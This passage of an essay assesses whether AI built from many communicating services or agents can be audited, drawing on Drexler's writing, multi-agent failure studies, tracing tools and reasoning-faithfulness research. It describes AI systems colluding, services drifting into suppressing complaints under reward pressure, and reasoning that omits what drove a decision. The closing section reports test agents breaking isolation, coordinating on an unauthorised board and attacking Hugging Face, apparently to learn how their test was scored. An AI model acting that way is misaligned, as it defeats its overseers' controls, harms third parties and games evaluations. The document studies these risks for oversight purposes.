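Someone also has to keep a record of the messages. Google's tracing system, Dapper, left out their contents, and many of Alibaba's traces had gaps. Clear messages between an AI system's services would not make it easier to audit if its owner's records had the same omissions.

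### Judging the whole from the messages

The evidence from software systems is least favourable to the third premise. The message that led to Google's user-ID outage was valid, and each service in a retry storm follows sensible rules.

Drexler conceded much of this at the start. In 2019 he wrote that perverse interactions among some sets of services would "likely be a routine occurrence". He also wrote that the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour, in which services might together act as if they were pursuing a goal nobody had given them, "call for further study". He saw no sharp line between agents and other systems, and noted that evolution had produced powerful agents from simpler ones without any designer intending it.

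The shop's services could together suppress complaints by accident. Suppose the shop scores them by how few complaints end in a refund, and retrains all four every month on the cases that scored best. The reader, which decides what counts as a complaint, may come to classify awkward complaints as general enquiries, and those never reach the investigator. No service has an instruction to suppress anything, and every message in the log is clear. An auditor who checks decisions against findings will see nothing wrong, because the misclassified complaints have no findings.

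He expected researchers to see perverse interactions often and learn from them, and he thought they would be easier to avoid among stable, task-focused components than an agent that rewrites itself would be to control. The comparison is plausible, but it gives little evidence about whether people can detect a bad interaction by reading.

Others have since treated interaction between AI systems as a danger in itself. In 2025 Lewis Hammond and colleagues published a survey of risks from multiple advanced AI systems, sorting them into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. All three can occur among systems that pass tests individually. The same year, in *Distributional AGI Safety*, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues argued that general ability might first appear in a group of coordinating agents, none of which has it alone. They agree with Drexler about the likely form of advanced AI, but conclude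 that evaluating agents individually isn't enough and call for auditable records and oversight of the interactions between agents.

Drexler's recent essays rely less on anyone understanding the whole. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* he says that specialised components stay comprehensible even when what they can do together exceeds our understanding, as with society. Drexler, in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, holds that a system can be trustworthy because of its structure, even if no component is. His model is the human organisation, which can send spacecraft to the Moon although nobody in it understands everything. (Organisations of the same kind also lost the Mars Climate Orbiter to a mismatch of units.)

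The structure he has in mind consists of systems that check one another, so it fails if they collude. Drexler (2025), in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, reprints a list from the 2019 report of the conditions that matter:

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| Few systems have to take part | Many have to take part |
| It works even if some refuse | One refusal is enough to spoil it |
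| The systems have similar histories and goals | Their training and goals differ or conflict |
| Any system can message any other | Messages pass only through limited channels |
| They deal with one another repeatedly and see what the others do | Each decision stands alone |

Drexler argues that good engineering already favours the conditions on the right. For example, several critics find more mistakes than one, and components with few connections are easier to maintain. Suppose any single critic misses 10% of bad refund decisions. If the shop uses four critics whose mistakes are independent, all four will miss only one bad decision in 10,000. But if the four critics are the same model with slightly different instructions, they may tend to miss the same decisions. In the worst case their mistakes overlap completely, and one bad decision in ten still gets through. This can happen without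 collusion, and the transcript will show four separate approvals.

An inspector therefore has to examine more than the messages. Judging whether the critics are independent requires knowing how developers trained them, and the permissions and network determine whether they can communicate privately. The shop could test the checks by planting bad decisions and counting how many get through, which is essentially a chaos experiment. But these tests cover only the kinds of mistake that somebody thinks to plant.

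### Whether developers will keep the structure

Drexler argued in his report that developers would have little reason to abandon services for a single agent. He reasoned that people want particular services from AI, so a general agent offers "no compelling value", and that it would be harder to build because somebody would have to pack every ability into it. He also argued that developers produce structure naturally, since they build broad systems by combining components rather than by dividing a universal one.

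Language models weakened the point about difficulty. In 2023 Drexler accepted that they show how one system can have very broad abilities, which he thought undercut his argument significantly but not decisively. He also accepted that general agents might be easier to reach than he had believed, and that people would probably develop them. The 2019 report had already predicted that somebody would build AGI "unless actively prevented", so this was only a partial reversal. A reply to the post on foundation models, also titled *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, went further, describing AI as heading towards "one huge system that acts as a unified entity" and GPT-4 as already more unified than Drexler's writing would have led people to expect.

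In an older objection, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern (2016) argued that systems restricted to being tools would tend to give way to agents, because a tool has to wait for a person to act on its answer, while an agent can act at once and choose what to look up or try next. The shop may begin by having its staff approve every refund, then find that they approve 99% of them and that customers dislike waiting. Richard Ngo, who commented on Drexler's report in 2019 after discussing it with him, was also sceptical that agents would lose out to services. A single agent keeps everything it has learned about a job in one place, which may matter a lot in long, open-ended work such as running a business.

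Drexler's case for specialisation now rests mainly on cost. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* he reasons that the computation needed to train a model grows with its size multiplied by the amount of training text, and that the best amount of text also grows with its size. The cost therefore rises with the square of the size:

```
models for the same budget = (size of large model / size of small model)²
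                           = (500 billion / 50 billion)²
                           = 100
```

The hundred small models together have ten times as many parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, as the large one. He concedes that specialisation takes more than computation, since experts have to choose the specialities, collect the data and coordinate the results, but he expects AI assistance to reduce that work. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) also argues that the field should specialise, but the prediction needs evidence of what developers are doing rather than what they should do.

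The evidence for a shift to compound systems with many components is mixed. Drexler writes in the *Framework* essay that such systems have become dominant. In the 2025 essay, he supports a similar claim with a list of products and savings that a language model compiled, and he warns readers not to cite its details as facts. The trend and the critics' objection can both be right, because a product may consist of many services with separate roles while nearly all of them call the same large model.

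Google's developers split applications mostly for reasons that had little to do with inspection, and AI developers will probably also choose structures for practical reasons. In 2019 Drexler called it fortunate that developers were already adopting the safer structure. If his forecast about vectors is right, the practical choice won't be the safer one for messages between services, because vectors are faster and more efficient but people can't read them.

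### A readable program and an unreadable model

The software record so far looks discouraging for Drexler, but it compares services with monoliths whose code engineers can read and whose calls they can follow. Engineers lose some of that ability when they divide a monolith into services, which is why the benefits of services are so hard to establish. They can't read a large AI model this way, so they wouldn't lose that ability by building AI from services instead.

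| What an inspector can examine | Inside each part | Between the parts |
|---|---|---|
| Software monolith | Code that people can read | Calls in the code, seldom recorded as they happen |
| Software services | Code that people can read | Messages that engineers can record |
| One large model | Numbers that people mostly can't read | No designed boundaries |
| AI services | Numbers that people mostly can't read | Messages that engineers can record |

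Everything readable in the shop's complaints agent stays readable when it is split into services, and the split adds places to look. AI services can therefore be easier to inspect than a single agent, even if every criticism in the earlier sections is correct and the same evidence makes engineers hesitate over software services.

This is the strongest argument for Drexler's claim, but the comparison should be with a realistic single agent. Few companies would give a single model a complaint and then see only the refund. The agent has to look up charges and request payments through ordinary programs, and the shop can log those calls. Both designs therefore leave a partial record. With the single agent, an auditor can see which records it looked up and what it paid, and may see its notes. With services, the auditor can also see what information the judge had when it decided. Each service still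 has an unreadable stretch between its input and output, but it is shorter than the single agent's. The drawbacks are that more messages can be lost, repeated or misunderstood, and that the shop has to maintain the records.

Which record is better depends partly on whether the messages mean what they appear to mean. To test this, the shop could have a person reword a sample of the investigator's findings without changing their meaning, then give both versions to the judge. If rewording changes the decision more often than sending the same findings twice does, the originals carry something that human readers miss. The services must also have no other way to share information, such as a common memory that nobody logs.

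The number of messages is also a problem. At 5,000 complaints a day and four messages each, reading every message for half a minute would take about 167 hours a day, or 21 people working full days. The shop would have to read a sample, which has the same drawbacks as sampling traces, or have another model read them all. That model would be another opaque service that somebody would have to check for mistakes.

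Researchers could test this claim directly by planting the same faults in both designs, then giving one group of auditors the single agent's log and another the services' messages. Each group would explain what went wrong and predict how the system would handle new complaints. If the groups did equally well at both tasks, the claim would be false for that system, even if the services' messages looked easier to follow.

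The comparison would also change if researchers learned to read a large model's internal workings reliably. A single model would then be more like the shop's original monolith, whose steps anyone who knew how to look could follow, and splitting it would again mean giving something up. The same methods would work inside each service, but dividing the system into services would no longer be the only way to see how it got from a complaint to a refund.

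## What systems of many AI agents have shown

Companies and researchers already run systems much like the shop's four complaint services. In a multi-agent system, several instances of an AI model, called agents, divide a task and exchange messages, usually in plain language. Agents may also use tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code. Developers can record the messages and tool use, and since 2025 researchers have collected large numbers of failed runs and asked people and models to explain them.

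### How these systems fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 traces from seven systems that write software, solve mathematics problems or answer general questions. The systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. Six experts began with 150 traces, which averaged over 15,000 lines each, and each expert spent more than 20 hours on them. Even if they had divided the traces equally, 20 hours would have given each expert only about a fifth of a second per line. The messages are in plain language, as Drexler hoped, but there are too many for anyone to read them all closely.

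From these traces the experts drew up a list of 14 kinds of failure in three groups, which they called MAST:

| Group | Share of failures | Commonest kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the system | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not noticing that the task is finished (12.4%), ignoring the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting differently from the stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), assuming instead of asking (6.8%) |
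| Checking the result | 24% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

About a third of the failures therefore arose in the coordination between agents. Many of the others might have happened even if the work had not been divided, since a single agent can also repeat itself or ignore a requirement. The groups are not fully distinct, though. Cemri and colleagues note that when information goes missing, one agent may have withheld it, another may have ignored it, or the system may have lost it.

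In one trace, a phone agent had the required username format but didn't send it to the supervisor agent, which didn't request it. The supervisor repeatedly tried to log in and failed. An auditor could check every message in that trace for false statements and find none, because the fault was a missing message.

Three experts labelled the same traces in three rounds of five traces each, rewriting the definitions between rounds. They reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled the full collection. Its kappa against the experts was 0.77, and it missed about a quarter of the failures they had marked.

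The failure rates are out of date, since most of the systems ran on GPT-4o and other models from 2025 or earlier. The finding about design may hold for longer. Cemri and colleagues tested ChatDev, a system in which agents play the staff of a software company. They improved its success rate by 15.6% with the same model by adding a step that checked the program against the purpose of the task.

Not all of MAST applies to agents that work for different owners and keep their information private. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists failures for that setting and leaves out MAST's categories of repeated steps, lost conversation history and restarted conversations, which need a shared process to occur. Those three made up about 21% of the failures that Cemri and colleagues counted. Other failures appear instead, such as agents never discovering that one of them has a useful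 ability.

### Finding the agent and the step

Someone investigating a wrong refund would want to know which agent made the decisive mistake, and at which step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built a benchmark for this, called Who&When, from the failure logs of 127 multi-agent systems. People marked the responsible agent and step in each log, and the researchers tested whether language models could find them. Scores have risen a lot since then:

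| Method | Transcripts | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best scores in 2025 | All | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5 alone | All 184 | 44.6% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5 with a filter | All 184 | 62.5% | 29.9% |
| Best method with the filter | All 184 | 72.3% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra alone | Short ones | 65.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | Long ones | 78.6% | 39.3% |

The filter comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*. They trained a small network on successful runs to score how unusual each step of a failed run looked. The filter keeps the most unusual fifth of the steps, plus the steps that led directly to them or followed from them. A language model then judges only those steps. The filter helped all six methods they tried it with. Zhou and colleagues had expected engineers to need similar help with the very long traces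 of ordinary services.

The last two rows come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Short transcripts average 9 steps and long ones 29. The percentages are consistent with a test on 63 short and 28 long transcripts, about half of the benchmark, so one transcript would change the long score by nearly four points. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of the long transcripts but the right step in only 36%. Models trained for this task can do better on other tests. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports 81% accuracy for the agent and 63% for the step on a different benchmark, where a general model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found the right step 33% of the time.

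People don't always agree on which agent and step caused a failure either. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. Suppose the shop's investigator misreads the charges and the critic approves the resulting refund. The critic's job was to catch such errors, so under this definition the critic made the decisive mistake, but a reasonable person might blame the investigator. When the paper's experts independently labelled 220 failures, their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale like kappa's. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accounts for such disagreement by scoring ranked lists of steps, including steps with less consensus.

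Chen and colleagues also measured how much the records matter. Who&When contains what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received, and they judged that nobody could reliably attribute at least 21% of its failures from such logs. For their own benchmark, they recorded everything sent to and from the models. When they hid the inputs and the description of the system, a model with search tools found the agent responsible for the failure in 54% of cases and the responsible step in 17%. With the full record, it found the agent in 66% and the step in 30%. This supports the view that inspection depends on what engineers record, but the model still missed the step in most cases. It also had the correct answer to the original task, which an auditor of a live system may lack. Without that answer, it found the step in 26% of cases.

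One of the three systems in that study had a single agent, so the results come close to a direct comparison of the two designs:

| System | Failed runs | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain-Agent, a team assembled for each task | 85 | 67.1% | 30.6% |
| Magentic-One, a team with fixed roles | 91 | 67.0% | 30.8% |
| SWE-Agent, one agent with tools | 44 | 63.6% | 29.6% |

For the single agent, "component" means a part such as its planning or tool-use module. The scores are almost the same, so they give no sign that a team's record is easier or harder to diagnose than a single agent's. But SWE-Agent repaired software while the two teams answered questions, and 44 failures are too few to show a modest difference. A fair test would give both designs the same tasks.

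### What a trace of agents contains

Engineers have carried tracing over from ordinary services with few changes. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, describe a tool that adds it to an existing multi-agent system. Developers mark a few points in their code, and the tool creates a span for the whole run, for each phase of the work, for each agent's turn, and for each model call, tool call and message. Part of the trace for a complaint about order 1041 might look like this:

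```
run: complaint about order 1041
├─ phase: investigation
│  └─ agent step: investigator
│     ├─ model call
│     ├─ tool call: look up charges
│     ├─ model call
│     └─ message sent to judge
└─ phase: decision
   └─ agent step: judge
      ├─ message received from investigator
      └─ model call
```

The tool uses OpenTelemetry, whose conventions for AI cover fields such as the company that supplies a model and the model requested.

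A model-call span can also hold a short preview of the prompt and a fingerprint, a code computed from the prompt's text. Identical prompts have the same fingerprint, so an engineer can tell whether a message changed on the way, but nobody can recover the words from the fingerprint. An auditor who wants to know exactly what the investigator told the judge needs the separate message record, which is optional and raises the same privacy problem that led Google to leave message contents out of Dapper.

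*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of agent logs published from 2024 to August 2026. It compares logging methods partly by what they record: the state of each agent, the inputs and results of its operations, times and costs, any reasoning the agent writes out, and permissions. Permissions matter a lot to an auditor, because a log may show that the judge ordered a £500 refund without showing whether it had the authority to do so. Some methods record from inside the agent's own software, and others intercept its calls at a tool or gateway, which requires no access to the agent.

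Wang and colleagues conclude that detailed logs may not contain enough evidence, and that two logs with the same structure may not mean the same thing. For example, one developer may record an "agent step" for every model call, while another developer records one for an afternoon's work. Huye and colleagues had the same problem with the word "service" at Meta.

Seyedghorban and colleagues' tool can also inject faults at the points it traces. It can delay, drop or shorten a message, make a tool time out, or return a garbled reply from a model. They ran 30 programming tasks five times each, with and without a one-second delay early in the run. In a simple system with two agents, delaying the message between them lengthened the run by an average of 1.3 seconds. In ChatDev, the same kind of delay added an average of 59 seconds, though the median was under 7 seconds.

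The researchers think a small disturbance spreads through many later steps. That may be right, but a one-second delay can add a minute only if the run takes a different course, and ChatDev's runs vary even without a delay. The average is nine times the median, which suggests that a few very long runs produced most of the effect. Some of those runs might have been long without the delay.

### When every call succeeds

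The faults on that list also occur in ordinary services. The list omits messages that are fluent and well-formed but false, which may be a more typical fault in a system of agents.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability*, ran a team of three agents on a set of 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires searching and using tools. In 98 runs, the team produced an answer that it marked as usable. The researchers had a model compare 30 of these answers with the correct ones, and it found 12 right and 18 wrong. The 18 runs with wrong answers had all ended normally.

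Three of their traces show how little a count of errors reveals:

- In the first, the team repeated a search and kept reopening the same pages about a poem. All seven actions succeeded, and the run failed.
- In the second, no tool returned an error and the run ended normally, but by an automatic measure the answer had almost nothing in common with the evidence collected.
- In the third, three attempts to run code failed, yet the answer matched the evidence well.

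A monitor that looked only for errors would flag the third run and pass the other two. Li and colleagues added checks for repeated actions and for searches that found nothing new. Of the 67 runs that produced no usable answer, 56 triggered at least one warning, and on average 58% of the text those runs processed came after the first warning. Such checks can catch an agent that is stuck, but not one that reaches a confident wrong answer in a few steps.

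Interfaces between ordinary services give some protection here. If the checkout sends the payment service a charge with no amount, the payment service can reject it. The shop's judge accepts any text the investigator writes, because no interface defines what a finding must contain. It would accept "The customer was charged twice" even if the investigator had mistaken a refund for a second charge. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes a classification of failures at such handoffs into four types: data gaps, referential drift, signal corruption and capability gaps. In the shop, referential drift might mean that the reader uses "the payment" for the first charge and the judge takes it to mean the second.

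The shop could require the investigator to fill in a form with the order number and the time, amount and bank reference of each charge. A program could then reject an incomplete form and check the references against the bank's records. This would restore some of the protection of an ordinary interface and give the auditor something definite to verify. But the form would cover only facts that the designers expected to need, and one reason to use language models is to handle complaints that nobody expected. Standard message formats for agents have the same limit. Cemri and colleagues observed agents misunderstanding one another inside a single system where the format was never a problem, and concluded that agents need to get better at working out what other agents need to be told.

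### Whether a run can be replayed

An engineer with a complete record of a run of agents can replay it much as the debugger rr replays a program, by supplying the recorded reply whenever an agent would call the model. The replay doesn't show what would have happened if the investigator had written something else, because the record has no reply to a message the judge never received. To find that out, the engineer has to run the model again, and it may behave differently even with the same input.

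An agent's results on the same task can vary considerably between runs. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), models attempted each task three times. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 91% of the general tasks at least once but only 75% all three times, so its results varied on 16% of them. The older Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower on both measures, but its results varied on only 10%.

Some of this variation is deliberate. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word (or part of a word), and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Developers can make it always pick the most likely one instead. Replies may still differ, because computers round numbers and the order of the arithmetic affects the rounding. For example, if a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 4 and 4 and then 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds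 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. When two words are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the text may then differ.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and others at Thinking Machines Lab traced much of the problem to the way servers group requests. A server handles several users' requests together, and the number in the group affects the order of the arithmetic. The researchers sent one model the same request 1,000 times, with random choice turned off, and got 80 different replies. After they rewrote the calculations so that group size no longer mattered, all 1,000 replies were identical, though the server ran more slowly.

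A company that runs its own models could adopt this, but one that rents a model can't control how the supplier groups requests, and the supplier may replace the model with a newer version. The order in which agents finish and the web pages they read can also vary. Even if each model call has only a 1% chance of coming out differently in a way that matters, a run of 50 calls has about a 39% chance of changing somewhere.

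Engineers can still learn from runs that don't repeat exactly. Chen and colleagues let a model rerun a failed system from a suspected step and test whether a change there would have altered the outcome. This raised its success at finding the decisive step from 30% to 33%. The shop could rerun complaint 1041 from the judge's step 20 times with the investigator's original finding and 20 times with a corrected one. If the judge refunds the wrong amount 15 times with the original finding and once with the corrected one, the original finding was almost certainly responsible. Like a medical trial, this method compares outcomes across two groups, and it takes 40 runs to answer one question about one complaint.

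### Whether written reasoning is a record

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and an auditor could treat it as an account of why an agent did something. But in 13.2% of the failures in MAST, an agent's action didn't match the reasoning it had just written. An auditor can see this kind of mismatch by comparing the reasoning with the action.

A harder case is reasoning that fits the action but leaves out what produced it. Researchers at Anthropic tested for this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. Both models are old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones, but the experiment shows that fluent, relevant reasoning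 can omit the deciding factor.

Zheng and colleagues found a related gap when they examined the internal activity of seven small models that were trying to locate a faulty step. They trained a simple classifier on that activity, using transcripts whose faulty step was already known. For Qwen 7B, the classifier picked the right step in 48% of the short transcripts, while the model's own best answers were right in 14%. They concluded that the models hold information that their answers don't express. However, the classifier might have learned general signs of a faulty step that the model never used. Zheng and colleagues partly addressed this doubt by altering the models while they ran, so that parts which attend to the faulty step had more influence on the answer. Qwen 7B's score rose to 30%. None of the seven models was larger than Qwen 7B, so the result may not carry over to the large models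 that companies use.

Messages between agents are more reliable evidence than reasoning in one respect, because the judge can't have used a finding it never received. This holds only if the agents have no other way to communicate.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could attack computer systems. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation. An independent investigation published that August by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 of the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them took part in a real attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

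Afterwards, the investigators counted the agents and the messages, worked out how many agents had joined the attack, and examined the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. METR judged that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored, not at stealing the answers. The agents' habit of writing in plain language helped the investigation, because nobody could have reached METR's conclusion from a list of network connections.

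That help came late. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible. METR and OpenAI published their reports on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack began. One person reading 70,000 messages at half a minute each would need about 73 eight-hour working days.

The incident also shows that a map of agents based on the intended design can miss connections between them. A trace that links agents only through their approved channels would have shown 1,200 unconnected runs. Each run might have looked odd by itself, but nobody would have seen the cooperation without looking at the board. Drexler's case for dividing AI into services relies on limited channels to make collusion harder, but here the designed limits did not hold in practice.
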